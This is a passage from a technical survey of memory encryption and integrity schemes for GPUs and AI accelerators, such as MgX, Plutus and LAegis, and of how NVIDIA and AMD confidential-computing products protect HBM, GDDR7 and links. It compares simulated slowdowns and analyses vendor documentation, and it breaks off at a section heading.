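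The relative gains are more informative. A protected GPU ran about twice as fast with PSSM and 4-byte MACs as it did with the processor design. Common counters made a protected GPU about 12% faster with separate MACs, and 22% faster when MACs caused no traffic.

The results differ even more for direct encryption, which slowed SEAL's networks by roughly a third and the 2021 analysis's benchmarks by 1% to 6%. Neither test included MACs or a tree. They differed mainly in their encryption engines, which could handle a quarter of the memory bandwidth in SEAL and all of it in the later work. Encryption without counters therefore need not slow a GPU much if the chip has room and power for enough engines.

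PSSM's figures leave some doubt about how many AES units are enough. Its simulated GPU had one per partition instead of two. At 13.6 GB/s each, these would handle only 435 GB/s in total, but three of the benchmarks used about 80% of the 868 GB/s memory bandwidth when unprotected. That limit would have slowed those three by more than a third and the average by nearly 10%, so the simulated units must have been faster than 13.6 GB/s to produce the reported average slowdown of 5.2%.

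## 2020 to 2026: protection fitted to what the accelerator is known to do

Common Counters and PSSM reduced the overhead of fetching security metadata, but both still keep counters in DRAM for all the data, with an integrity tree above them. A counter records how many times the chip has written the data to DRAM. If the chip can compute this number from information it already has, it doesn't have to store the counter in DRAM. It doesn't need the tree either, because an attacker can't roll back a number that never leaves the chip.

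A general-purpose processor can't work out the number, since a program may write to any address any number of times. A neural-network accelerator runs the layers of a network in a fixed order and writes each result at a known step. GPUs are in between, because they run arbitrary programs, but many of those programs leave their input unchanged and read it in order.

### MgX: counters from the schedule

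In *MgX* (2020), Hua, Umar and colleagues replaced stored counters with numbers that a neural-network accelerator calculates as it runs. Their design, which later papers spell MGX, keeps two counts in on-chip registers. The model count goes up when the accelerator loads new weights, and the input count goes up with each new input. The control unit also knows which layer is running. From these numbers, the accelerator derives a version, which takes the place of the counter in counter-mode encryption:

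version of weights = model count

version of a layer's data = input count ‖ layer number

The symbol ‖ joins the two numbers, and the layer number identifies the layer that will read the data. Suppose the model count is 5, input 42 is an image, and the network has three layers that alternate between two DRAM buffers, A and B.

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Input 42 arrives | | image to A, version 42‖1 |
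| Layer 1 | weights, version 5; A, version 42‖1 | output to B, version 42‖2 |
| Layer 2 | weights, version 5; B, version 42‖2 | output to A, version 42‖3 |
| Layer 3 | weights, version 5; A, version 42‖3 | result to B, version 42‖4 |
| Input 43 arrives | | image to A, version 43‖1 |

Buffer A receives versions 42‖1, 42‖3 and 43‖1, so no pad repeats. The weights keep version 5 throughout because the accelerator only reads them. Suppose an attacker has recorded the image and its MAC from buffer A and puts both back just before layer 3. The engine calculates the MAC with version 42‖3, but the old MAC used 42‖1, so the check fails and the accelerator detects the replay without needing a tree.

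Hua and colleagues require every write to an address to use a new version number, and every read to use the version number of the latest write there. The accelerator can read addresses in any order and any number of times. It can also write them in any order, as long as it writes each address only once per version number. A layer that writes partial results several times therefore needs several layer numbers. Networks that skip some calculations depending on the input still work, because leaving a version number unused is safe. With 64-bit version numbers, 8 bits of which hold the layer number, the accelerator can process 2⁵⁶ inputs before it needs a new key.

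Training works similarly. The input count goes up with each training step, and the model count goes up each time the accelerator updates the weights. One count is enough for all the weights because every update rewrites them all.

The approach also suits some other specialised chips. A video decoder writes each frame to memory once, so the frame number can serve as its version number. If frame 8 depends on the frames before and after it, the decoder reads them with versions 7 and 9, even though it decoded frame 9 first.

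### One MAC per transfer

Without counters and a tree, MACs are the only metadata left in DRAM. A processor needs a MAC for each 64-byte line because it may read any line on its own. An accelerator moves several kilobytes at a time, so one MAC can cover much more data. The size of the block each MAC covers must evenly divide both the amount the accelerator writes at once and the amount it reads at once. For example, if it writes 3 KB and reads 2 KB at a time, each MAC can cover 1 KB.

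Hua and colleagues used an 8-byte MAC for each 1 KB, which adds 0.8% to the data. The same MAC on every 64-byte line would add 12.5%. They compared MgX with protection like that of the original SGX by simulating a Xilinx accelerator design with two channels of DDR3 memory. The simulated accelerator ran four image-recognition networks.

| | Extra memory traffic, inference | Extra memory traffic, training | Extra running time, inference | Extra running time, training |
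|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style protection | 29.0% | 33.9% | 15% | 24% |
| MgX | 0.8% | 0.2% | under 1% | under 1% |

The training figures are rough estimates. The accelerator could only run inference, so the researchers imitated most of the training calculations with inference operations and left out the weight updates.

MgX also needs encryption engines, and the paper's estimate of their size is less convincing. The estimate is for an engine that handles 8 gigabits per second (1 GB/s) and uses 16% as much programmable logic as the accelerator. The simulated memory can transfer about 21 GB/s, so matching it would take about 21 such engines, which together would use more than three times as much logic as the accelerator.

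### Where a schedule is not enough

MgX would fail for a program whose writes depend on its data. For example, a program that counts the colours in an image adds one to the total for each pixel's colour, so nobody can say in advance how often it will write to each address.

GPUs have a further problem even with regular programs, because the second-level cache controls when a changed line goes to DRAM and may write the same line once or several times while a kernel runs. The accelerators for which Hua and colleagues designed MgX avoid this problem because their control units move data explicitly instead of relying on a cache.

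A wrong version could compromise security as well as performance, because two writes to the same address with the same version would reuse a pad. A GPU that runs arbitrary programs therefore needs ordinary counters to fall back on.

### The adaptive design of 2022: data that never change

In *Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs* (2022), Yuan, Awad and colleagues kept the usual counters, MACs and tree but let the GPU skip them where it could. Small detectors in each memory partition monitor how a program uses its data. The researchers designed this for GDDR and considered HBM inside the GPU's package out of an attacker's reach.

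One detector identifies read-only data. If the GPU has never changed the data, there is no older copy to replay, so a MAC is enough to protect it. But if the host overwrites an input buffer between kernels, an attacker could restore an earlier kernel's input, so the encryption still needs a counter that changes when the host supplies new input. All read-only data can share one such counter, which stays on the chip and needs no tree.

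The detector has 1,024 bits, each representing a 16 KB region. When the host copies data into a region, the GPU sets that region's bit to 1. The first write by a kernel changes the bit to 0, and from then on the region uses ordinary split counters.

Suppose the shared counter is 3 and a kernel writes to the third line of a read-only region. The engine sets the region's major counter to 3, the third line's minor counter to 1 and the other minor counters to 0. The GPU doesn't have to re-encrypt the other lines, because the engine had already used a major counter of 3 and a minor counter of 0 for all read-only data. The tree now covers the region's counters too.

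A large memory has more regions than the detector has bits, so several regions share a bit. A write to one of them makes the GPU treat the others as changed too. This causes unnecessary traffic but is safe, because a write can never make the GPU treat changed data as read-only.

Some programs load new input into the same buffer before every kernel. For these, the design includes a command that makes a region read-only again. The GPU first scans the region's counters and adjusts the shared counter so that new input does not use the same pad as old input. Any other read-only data encrypted with the old shared counter must then be re-encrypted.

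### Streamed data and shared MACs

GDDR lacks the error-correction chips that can store MACs in server memory. According to NVIDIA documentation quoted by Yuan and colleagues, turning on error correction takes up 6.25% of a GDDR card's memory and about 20% of its bandwidth. They also rejected the 4-byte MACs that PSSM had used to save traffic, arguing that a MAC for a single line needs at least 50 bits.

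The proposed alternative was to use fewer MACs. When a program reads a whole 4 KB chunk, one 8-byte MAC can cover all 32 of its lines. Checking that MAC requires the entire chunk, however, which is wasteful when the program reads only a few scattered lines. The GPU therefore reserves space for both per-line and per-chunk MACs and chooses between them as the program runs.

The engine initially treats every chunk as streamed. As lines arrive, it calculates their MACs and holds them in the MAC cache. Once it has all 32 MACs, it combines them and compares the result with the stored chunk MAC.

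Meanwhile, a tracker records which of the chunk's lines the program has used. After 32 accesses or 6,000 clock cycles, it checks whether the program has used them all and updates the prediction. Each partition has eight trackers, so it can track eight chunks at once. If a prediction is wrong, the next step depends on whether the data have changed.

| GPU expected | Program did | Data | Extra work on a read |
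|---|---|---|---|
| streaming | scattered access | read-only | fetch the line MACs, which are still valid |
| streaming | scattered access | changed | fetch the whole chunk, check it and rebuild the line MACs |
| scattered access | streaming | read-only | none |
| scattered access | streaming | changed | bring the chunk MAC up to date |

The GPU's cores use the data before the check finishes. With a chunk MAC, an attacker's change can therefore affect the calculation for thousands of cycles before the GPU raises an error.

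Yuan and colleagues simulated a GPU with 336 GB/s of GDDR bandwidth and ran fifteen memory-intensive programs.

| Design | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Processor-style protection | 53.9% |
| Common Counters | 49.4% |
| PSSM | 18.6% |
| Adaptive design | 8.09% |
| Adaptive design with unlimited detectors | 6.76% |

The abstract of Yuan's dissertation, *Bandwidth-Efficient Secure Memory Designs for GPUs* (2023), reports that the slowdown fell from 53.9% to 10.2% over fourteen programs, but the dissertation's chapter on the design gives the same figures as the table. In either case, the slowdown is roughly half of PSSM's.

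Metadata traffic fell from 189% of ordinary data traffic to 6%. It was 17% with PSSM, and detecting read-only data alone reduced this to 13%, so most of the further saving came from chunk MACs. The detectors needed only 5.3 KB of storage for the whole GPU. Detection was 89% accurate for read-only data and 83% accurate for streaming. Energy per instruction was 6% higher than without protection, compared with 115% higher for the processor-style design, but these figures leave out the AES and MAC engines.

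Results for individual programs varied widely around the averages. In the physics simulation fdtd2d, 99.9% of accesses were to read-only data and 99.4% were streamed, and metadata added only 0.8% to the traffic. Graph search and the fluid simulation lbm still had relatively high slowdowns because they write a lot of data or access it in a scattered order. None of the fifteen programs was a language model, but a language model generating text reads weights that never change, mostly in long runs, so in this respect it may be closer to fdtd2d than to graph search.

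### Plutus: recognising familiar values

Shared MACs help little when a program accesses scattered memory addresses. For such programs, *Plutus* (Abdullah, Zhou and Awad, 2023) describes a way to check some data without fetching a MAC.

The method relies on AES-XTS, under which any change to a ciphertext block scrambles the whole plaintext block. GPU programs use many of the same values repeatedly. If a decrypted block consists mostly of values the GPU has handled recently, it is almost certainly genuine.

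Each memory partition keeps a list of 256 recent 32-bit values and compares only their upper 28 bits, so nearly equal numbers also match. A random value matches one of the entries with a probability of 256/2²⁸, or 2⁻²⁰. A 16-byte block holds four values, and Plutus requires at least three matches:

P(three matches out of four) ≈ 4 × (2⁻²⁰)³ = 2⁻⁵⁸

This probability is smaller than the 2⁻⁵⁶ chance of guessing SGX's 56-bit MAC. The GPU reads 32 bytes at a time, so both 16-byte blocks must pass. If either fails, the engine fetches the MAC and checks it as usual.

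Checking for familiar values would not stop replay on its own, because an old block may contain familiar values too. Plutus therefore adds a counter to the XTS tweak and protects the counters with a tree. An old ciphertext decrypted with the current counter turns into random data.

The GPU can skip updating the MAC on a write only if the data will still pass the check later. A quarter of the list therefore holds frequent values that the GPU never removes. If enough of the written values match these entries, the engine skips the update.

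Someone watching the memory bus can see when the GPU fetches no MAC and infer that the data contain common values. Abdullah and colleagues consider this leak limited and exclude access patterns from their threat model.

Plutus also has compact counters, with 3 bits for each 32 bytes of data and their own small tree. These are usually enough because GPUs rarely rewrite most data. When a compact counter reaches 7, the engine must look up the ordinary counter instead. If eight of the 64 counters in a block reach 7, the GPU stops using that block of compact counters so it doesn't keep making two lookups.

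Plutus's largest gain came from a simpler change, hashing metadata in 32-byte blocks instead of PSSM's 128-byte ones. This enlarges the tree from 145 KB to 1.33 MB but avoids fetching neighbouring counters that the program doesn't need.

| Change | Average speed gain over PSSM |
|---|---|
| Recognising familiar values | 4.94% |
| Compact counters | 2.07% |
| 32-byte metadata blocks | 10.57% |
| All three | 16.86% |

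Metadata traffic fell by 48.14%, and protection's power overhead fell from 36.9% to 17.8%. The paper's conclusion reports smaller improvements, an 11.65% gain in speed and a 42.14% reduction in traffic, without explaining the difference.

Abdullah and colleagues don't state Plutus's average slowdown relative to an unprotected GPU. Their baseline was PSSM with an 8-byte MAC for every 32 bytes, which had slowed programs by 42% in PSSM's own tests. Plutus's 16.86% gain over that baseline would leave a slowdown of about 32%, although the two papers used different programs. PSSM was faster with one 8-byte MAC per 128-byte line, which slowed programs by only 19.1%.

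Abdullah and colleagues also give a reason to protect memory that applies to HBM. GPU makers buy memory stacks from other companies. If the GPU chip protects its own data, its maker can choose the cheapest or fastest memory without trusting the supplier's security.

### Delta counters

Yuan's dissertation describes another way to shrink counters. In most of the GPU programs he studied, all data shared one major counter, and the minor counters within a 16 KB region were often close in value. His design keeps a few major counters on the chip. For each region, it stores only the lowest minor counter and how far the most common and highest ones are above it, which takes less than 2 bytes.

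The engine no longer has the exact counter for each line, so it tries the possible values until the MAC matches. If the lowest counter is 5, the most common is 6 and the highest is 8, the engine tries 6 first and then the other values from 5 to 8. The first attempt is usually right because, in regions where the counters differed little, an average of 87% of them had the most common value. Further attempts add latency, which a GPU tolerates well, but no memory traffic.

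To avoid separate MAC traffic, the design compresses each 128-byte line and stores the MAC in the freed space. Yuan reports an average slowdown of 2.01% in simulation with both measures, assuming that compression and decompression take only two cycles. Storing the MACs in error-correction chips instead gave a slowdown of 2.83%.

Trying several counters creates a risk of replay. If a line's counter is now 8, an attacker could put back the line and MAC from when the counter was 6. The engine would try 6 first, and the old MAC would match. To guarantee freshness, the design needs another check that rejects recent but outdated counters.

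### Neural-network accelerators after MgX

Several later designs also derive counters from how a neural network runs. TNPU keeps one version number for each data structure, and SoftVN lets software supply the version numbers. According to Abdullah and colleagues, SoftVN works only if a program updates each group of data in order, one location at a time. These designs still leave MACs in DRAM, and Abdullah and colleagues suggest combining them with Plutus.

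Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, reduce MAC traffic by keeping one MAC per layer on the chip. The engine computes this layer MAC by XORing the MACs of all the layer's blocks, and the result has to match when the next layer reads those blocks. *SeDA* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the same work, describes the same design, plus a MAC for the whole model.

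XOR gives the same total in any order, so if the block MACs don't depend on position, an attacker can swap two blocks of a layer's data without changing the total. Xuan and colleagues prevent this by including the address, version, layer and block number in each block's MAC.

Layers also divide their data into overlapping tiles, and consecutive layers may use tiles of different shapes. If the engine counted an overlapping part twice, the totals would not match. Xuan and colleagues therefore choose blocks that fit evenly into both the tiles and their overlaps. For instance, if tiles are six columns wide and neighbours share two, blocks two columns wide fit both. The accelerator can check the whole model's MAC only when inference ends, so it must withhold the result until then.

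Their method of using fewer encryption engines is much riskier. They run AES once for each block of data. To make a separate pad for each 16-byte piece of the block, they XOR the result with different combinations of round keys, the intermediate keys that AES calculates from its main key. The pads of two pieces therefore differ only by an XOR of round keys. If an attacker knows that both pieces contain zeros, which are common in neural networks, XORing their ciphertexts reveals this difference. If the difference is a single round key, the attacker can calculate the main AES-128 key from it.

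The accelerator hardly needs this shortcut. Xuan and colleagues report that a pipelined AES unit encrypts 16 GB/s at 1 GHz, so two standard units could keep up with the 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth in their simulated server accelerator. They also report that their design runs 12.3% faster than earlier ones, but part of that speedup comes from encryption that is probably unsafe.

### LAegis: using HBM as trusted storage

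*LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026), by contrast, leaves HBM in plaintext and uses it to store metadata for data elsewhere. It is designed for unified virtual memory, which lets a GPU work on more data than its own memory can hold. The GPU and the host share one set of addresses, and the driver transfers pages from the host's memory when the GPU needs them.

In confidential mode, pages cross the PCIe link encrypted. Both ends keep a count of messages and use it as the initialization vector (IV), which must never repeat under the same key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, explains that each channel keeps a separate IV for each direction.

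A page's initialization vector (IV) depends on its place in the sequence of pages sent, so the host's processor can't safely encrypt a page until it knows when it will send that page, and the GPU has to wait in the meantime.

Yang and Jog measured the delay on an H100 with a fifth-generation Xeon. The driver encrypted data at only about 1.3 GB/s, because it used a single thread and ordinary software. Yet that thread was idle 87% of the time on average, waiting for the GPU to request more pages.

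LAegis uses this idle time to encrypt pages in advance. It gives each 2 MB block of memory its own IV, combining a 19-bit block number with a 77-bit value that starts at random and increases as the block moves. The host and the GPU each keep a table of these IVs, so the processor can encrypt pages in any order. The processor starts with pages that the GPU has requested but the driver hasn't yet processed, then encrypts others.

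The GPU's table takes up 8 MB in each HBM stack. It needs no integrity tree because Yang and Jog assume that attackers can't read or change HBM. If an attacker could change the table, rolling back an IV could make a pad repeat, so the table would need its own protection. The host can keep its table in memory protected by TDX.

Yang and Jog tested LAegis in a simulator, using delays measured on the real machine. On average over 16 programs, it ran 2.22 times as fast as today's confidential mode, and 2.74 times as fast when the driver also prefetched pages more aggressively. Compared with an ideal system that hides all encryption time, LAegis was 5.8% slower with normal prefetching and 40.3% slower with aggressive prefetching. These percentages don't measure the slowdown relative to a machine without confidential computing.

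Adding a hardware AES engine to the host's processor without changing the IVs helped much less, making programs only 1.19 times as fast as in today's mode with normal fetching. The order in which the two sides had to use their IVs therefore slowed programs more than the speed of AES did.

Yang and Jog trust HBM because it is built into the GPU's package and because no one has published a Rowhammer attack on it. They note that GPUHammer, a Rowhammer attack on a GPU, worked on GDDR6. LAegis doesn't test the assumption that HBM can be trusted.

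### The designs compared

All the slowdowns below come from simulations. The highest memory bandwidth stated for any of them is 868 GB/s, in the Plutus tests, which is less than 5% of the 19.2 TB/s that NVIDIA lists for Rubin. Metadata traffic grows in proportion to data traffic, so the percentage slowdowns could be similar on faster memory if the chip also had proportionally more encryption engines and metadata caches.

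| Design | Guarantee | Main assumption | Remaining slowdown | Simulated or built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MgX | confidentiality, integrity and freshness | the accelerator writes each address once per version | under 1% | simulated, about 21 GB/s |
| Adaptive GPU design | confidentiality, integrity and freshness | most data are read-only or streamed; otherwise it is slower but still safe | 8.09%, or 10.2% in the dissertation's abstract | simulated, 336 GB/s |
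| Plutus | confidentiality, integrity and freshness | altered data almost never decrypt to familiar values | not stated; 16.86% faster than PSSM | simulated, 868 GB/s |
| Delta counters | confidentiality and integrity; freshness needs a further check | nearby counters stay close and data compress well | 2.01% | simulated |
| Layer MACs (Xuan and colleagues) | integrity; confidentiality doubtful because the pads are related | the schedule and tile shapes are known in advance | not comparable; 12.3% faster than earlier designs | simulated, 10 to 20 GB/s |
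| LAegis | all three for pages between host and GPU; no encryption of HBM | attackers cannot read or change HBM | 5.8% or 40.3% against an ideal confidential system | simulated, with measurements from a real H100 |

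## 2022 to 2026: which memory shipping GPUs encrypt

NVIDIA announced its H100 GPU in 2022 and opened the chip's confidential mode to early users in July 2023. To protect the GPU's own memory, NVIDIA's engineers started from a feature for protecting Hollywood films and used none of the counters, MACs or trees from the research designs.

NVIDIA's GPUs could already set aside a video protected region, an area of GPU memory for a film's decoded frames. A secured display engine can read the region and send the frames to a screen. Any other engine that reads from the region gets a fault if it then tries to write outside it. Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues (2024) write in *Creating the First Confidential GPUs* that a few people at NVIDIA wondered whether the same approach could protect computation.

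Nvidia's engineers first tried confidential computing on Ampere, the generation before the H100. Only a secure microcontroller could carry data out of the protected area, and it encrypted the data on the way. This kept a customer's data secret but not their code, and guaranteed the integrity of neither. Full protection needed new hardware in Hopper, the H100's generation, and the engineers requested it late in the chip's development.

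### Access control around plaintext HBM

The H100 divides its memory into an unprotected part and a "compute protected region", which holds the customer's code and data in plaintext. The GPU guards the access routes to that region. The table combines the descriptions by Dhanuskodi and colleagues and by Nertney and Mandakolathur.

| Route to the protected data | What the GPU does |
|---|---|
| Host processor, over PCIe | a firewall blocks the protected region and most control registers |
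| Another GPU, over NVLink | a second firewall blocks the protected region |
| The GPU's copy engines | they encrypt everything they write outside the region, with AES-GCM |
| The GPU's other engines | they cannot write outside the region unless their hardware encrypts the data |
| Debugging port and management controller | the GPU disables the port and reports only basic health information to the controller |
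| Next customer, after a reset | the GPU erases its memory first |
| Wires between the GPU chip and HBM | no protection besides the package |

When the hospital's virtual machine sends a prompt to its language model, the driver encrypts the prompt and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of main memory that the host can also read. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks and decrypts it, and writes the plaintext to the protected region. The compute units then process it at full HBM speed. The answer returns through the same steps in reverse.

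This design depends more on correct configuration than memory encryption does. A GPU with encrypted memory could make a customer's old data unreadable by discarding the key, but the H100 has to overwrite the data. The firewalls also work only when switched on, so the attestation report covers selected important registers that show whether the GPU has set up confidential mode properly. Dhanuskodi and colleagues considered it impractical to measure every register and all of the memory, because NVIDIA would need a known correct value for each.

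*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent analysis, describes the result as extending the trust boundary from the processor to the GPU. On Hopper, HBM lies inside that boundary.

### "Basic" and "sophisticated" attackers

Dhanuskodi and colleagues explain the plaintext HBM by saying that on-package HBM is "considered secure against common physical attack tools, such as interposers". This explanation appears in a list of things that run as fast in confidential mode as outside it. They do not estimate how much encryption would have slowed the GPU.

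Hopper's schedule may also have mattered, because the team was already asking for features late, and putting an encryption engine in every memory controller is probably a larger change than adding access checks. This would not explain the designs of later generations, for which NVIDIA had years to prepare.

The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur gives interposers as examples of the "basic" physical attacks that confidential mode should withstand, but gives no example of the "sophisticated" attacks it excludes. NVIDIA also uses "sophisticated" loosely. Its release notes from the same month, August 2025, warn that a "sophisticated attacker with physical or logical superuser access" could record ciphertext and try to break it (NVIDIA, 2025), but a PCIe interposer also records traffic. Opening the GPU's package to reach HBM is presumably a sophisticated attack, but neither document classifies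 it.

Even in the basic category, NVIDIA cannot deliver all the promised protection alone, because DDR memory belongs to the host processor. AMD and Intel both put attacks like TEE.fail out of scope, so a customer with a confidential GPU depends on a host whose maker excludes an attack that NVIDIA aims to stop.

In Hopper, NVIDIA also accepted some plaintext outside the package, so the package can't explain everything that Hopper leaves unencrypted. A customer whose model needs several GPUs can use a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one virtual machine controls all eight GPUs in a server. The GPUs encrypt their traffic with the host but exchange data with each other in plaintext over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. These signals cross circuit boards on wires that are easier to reach than those of HBM.

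### Blackwell and Rubin: encrypted links, unencrypted HBM

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, closes this gap by encrypting NVLink. It also supports TDISP, a faster alternative to bounce buffers. This protocol lets a confidential virtual machine admit the GPU to its TEE, and the two then exchange data directly while the PCIe hardware encrypts the link. The processor and the GPU must both support this, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic.

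NVIDIA's software did not yet support everything the hardware could do. Its August 2025 release allowed only one B200, a Blackwell GPU with HBM, per confidential virtual machine, and still moved data through bounce buffers. NVIDIA called the one-GPU limit temporary, but while it lasted, customers whose models needed two B200s could not benefit from encrypted NVLink.

Some writers say the B100 and B200 also encrypt their HBM, but a phrase in the white paper that seems to support them is poor evidence. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". The hypervisor cannot reach these keys, and the GPU destroys them at a reset. However, the passage covers both Hopper and Blackwell, and NVIDIA's own engineers had written that Hopper doesn't encrypt HBM. The phrase may refer to the keys for transfers into and out of GPU memory.

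The release notes are better evidence. NVIDIA describes confidential mode on the B200 and on another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, in almost identical paragraphs. Both mention one GPU per virtual machine, encrypted transfers through a bounce buffer, and the lack of key rotation (regular replacement of the encryption key). For the RTX PRO 6000, NVIDIA adds that the GPU encrypts traffic to and from external DRAM. It would probably have included this for the B200 if it applied there too, so the B100 and B200 most likely keep plaintext in HBM, although NVIDIA has not said so explicitly.

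NVIDIA describes a confidential mode for Rubin that covers a whole rack, including its CPUs, its 72 GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. A model spread over many GPUs needs this because its data constantly move between them. However, encrypted links don't imply encrypted HBM4. Rubin's memory is still in the same package as the GPU, so NVIDIA's reason for leaving Hopper's HBM in plaintext would also apply to Rubin.

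### RTX PRO 6000: encrypted GDDR7

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic to and from its GDDR7 memory, which has a bandwidth of 1,597 GB/s. That is over 50% more than the EPYC 9996 reaches with ordinary modules and almost twice the 868 GB/s of the fastest GPU in the simulations. A commercial GPU can therefore encrypt its memory traffic at well over a terabyte per second.

NVIDIA doesn't name the cipher in its release notes, mention MACs, counters or replay protection, or give a measurement of the slowdown. AES-XTS alone, which adds no memory traffic, would fit the short description, but so would several stronger designs.

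Anyone with the card could narrow this down by comparing its available memory and bandwidth with confidential mode on and off. Noticeably less available memory in confidential mode would suggest stored metadata. Eight-byte MACs for 128-byte lines, for example, would take up about 6 GB of the card's 96 GB, unless the GPU stored them elsewhere. A program that streams through a large array would show any loss of bandwidth. In the simulations, encryption without counters slowed GPUs by 1% to 6%, while designs with separately stored MACs usually slowed them far more.

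Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, and the August 2025 release doesn't support the usual CUDA function for measuring elapsed time on the GPU. A tester would have to time the program with the host's clock and run it for several seconds, so that the delay in starting it hardly matters. If the GPU also encrypts its memory in ordinary mode, the two modes would show no difference, and the tester would have to compare the measured bandwidth with the card's rated bandwidth.

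The B200 may differ because its memory is in a different place and NVIDIA encrypts whatever an attacker can reach. Cost could also explain the difference, since the B200's bandwidth is about 8 TB/s and encrypting it would take five times the throughput.

The H100 is a closer match. Its faster version has 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, about twice that of the RTX PRO 6000, and both chips use TSMC's 4N process. If NVIDIA could build engines for 1.6 TB/s into the cheaper product, it could probably have built them for 3.35 TB/s into the H100. The assumed attacker is therefore the better of the two explanations for Hopper, although the late start complicates it. The comparison doesn't settle whether NVIDIA could build engines for Rubin's HBM4, which runs at 22 TB/s by the company's earlier figure and 19.2 TB/s by its current listing.

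The GDDR7 wires are not easy to tap either. Each of the 512 data wires has to carry about 25 gigabits per second to reach the card's bandwidth, several times the speed of the DDR5 wires that TEE.fail recorded, and no connector gives access to them. NVIDIA apparently still considered them exposed enough to encrypt the data they carry.

### AMD's Helios: which memory?

AMD's Helios rack contains 72 MI455X GPUs, each with 432 GB of HBM4 in its package, and 18 EPYC processors, each with 1 TB of DDR5 in ordinary modules. In a July 2026 brochure, AMD (2026) lists "memory encryption" among the rack's security features but does not specify whether it covers the HBM4, the DDR5 or both.

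According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), AMD's security slide at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, included "SEV-SNP external memory encryption". SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's EPYC processors, which suggests that the encryption applies to their DDR5.

AMD's other documents fit this reading. In its white paper on the GPU's architecture, AMD describes a TEE and optional encryption on the links between GPUs. It also describes the HBM4 in detail but doesn't mention encrypting it. In its launch announcement, AMD (2026) lists secure boot and encrypted links but not memory encryption. AMD could conceivably call HBM4 "external" because the stacks are separate from the GPU's own chips, but it has not said that it does, so the brochure is not evidence that a GPU with encrypted HBM has shipped.

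If only the DDR5 is encrypted, the feature covers 18 TB of the rack's 49 TB of memory, but less than 2% of its memory bandwidth. At AMD's maximum of 1.6 TB/s per processor, the rack's DDR5 supplies about 29 TB/s, compared with 1.7 PB/s from HBM4.

The MI455X can encrypt traffic on its links to other GPUs with AES-256-GCM, which includes an integrity check. These links carry up to 3.6 TB/s, counting both directions, while the GPU's HBM4 delivers 23.3 TB/s. If the cryptographic units keep up with the links at full speed, encrypting HBM4 would take about six and a half times their throughput, though that throughput would already be more than twice the memory bandwidth of the RTX PRO 6000. Replay protection is also easier for links than for memory, since both ends of a link can count messages.

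ServeTheHome also reports a footnote on AMD's slide, according to which today's MI455X keeps a customer's data and models secret from a hostile hypervisor but doesn't fully protect their integrity against it. Encrypting HBM4 wouldn't necessarily fix such a weakness. If the hypervisor can make the GPU itself write false data to a customer's memory, the encryption engine will encrypt that data as usual and, in a design with MACs, compute a valid MAC for it.

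The main obstacle to tapping the HBM4 would be reaching its connections inside the package without breaking the GPU. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* counts 24,576 data connections between the GPU and its 12 stacks, but an attacker wouldn't need them all, just as TEE.fail needed only one DDR5 channel. Each connection runs at roughly 7.6 gigabits per second, which is slower than the GDDR7 wires on NVIDIA's card.

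Intel's description of its TME engine alone doesn't establish whether Xeon Max, a server processor with HBM in its package, encrypts the data it sends to that HBM. Intel says the engine protects the "external memory buses", but the connections to HBM leave the processor chip without leaving the package, so "external" may not include them. AMD's slide raises the same question.

| GPU | Memory and peak bandwidth | Links to other GPUs | Encryption of GPU memory |
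|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM, 3.35 TB/s | plaintext | none, according to NVIDIA's engineers |
| B200 | HBM, about 8 TB/s | encrypted, but not usable in the August 2025 release | none announced; probably plaintext |
| Rubin | HBM4, 22 TB/s (19.2 TB/s in NVIDIA's current listing) | encrypted | not established |
| RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7, 1.6 TB/s | no NVLink | yes; cipher and integrity protection not stated |
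| MI455X | HBM4, 23.3 TB/s | optional encryption | not specified; the announced feature probably covers host DDR5 |

### What confidential-mode benchmarks measure

NVIDIA has said that some workloads run at about 98% of normal speed in confidential mode. On a GPU with plaintext HBM, this figure doesn't measure how much encrypting that memory would slow it down, because the GPU reads and writes HBM the same way in both modes. Dhanuskodi and colleagues list memory bandwidth and raw computing speed as unaffected by confidential mode.

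The slowdown comes from the connection to the host. On early H100 systems, the CPU could reportedly encrypt only about 4 GB/s, which limited transfers in both directions. Each transfer also took longer to start because the data had to go through a bounce buffer and the driver had to encrypt the commands it sent to the GPU. Some programs let the GPU read the host's memory directly. In confidential mode, the driver instead encrypts and copies whole pages, which is slower.

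Suppose an H100 runs a language model with 70 GB of weights for a single user. Loading the weights at 4 GB/s takes 17.5 seconds, but happens only once. For each new token (a word or part of one), the GPU reads all the weights from HBM, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s. Very little data crosses the PCIe link in that time. If the encrypted commands add 0.4 milliseconds per token, the model runs at 98% of its normal speed.

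If encrypting HBM reduced its bandwidth by a tenth, reading the weights would take about 23 milliseconds and the speed would fall to 89% of normal. A benchmark with plaintext HBM does not measure this loss. It can also be misleading, because the workloads that do best in today's confidential mode often keep their data in HBM and read it repeatedly. Those limited by memory bandwidth would slow down the most if encryption reduced it.

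Poor results can come from slow transfers to the GPU even when HBM runs at full speed. A program that copies 4 GB to the GPU and then works on the data for a tenth of a second takes about 0.16 seconds over an ordinary PCIe link at 64 GB/s. If encryption on the host limits the copy to 4 GB/s, the program takes 1.1 seconds, about seven times as long. Faster host encryption or TDISP would remove most of this delay without any change to the GPU's memory.

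A benchmark on the RTX PRO 6000 could be more relevant, because that card encrypts its own memory. The test would have to keep its data on the card and use most of the card's memory bandwidth. Otherwise, it would mainly measure the link to the host again.

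## What encrypting HBM would cost in bandwidth, latency, area and power

NVIDIA's engineers didn't quantify the overhead of encrypting the H100's HBM, but published figures for AES circuits allow a rough estimate. The overhead depends on the level of protection. AES-XTS alone needs encryption engines but adds no memory traffic. MACs take up memory and bandwidth, and counters with an integrity tree take up more of both.

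### How many engines

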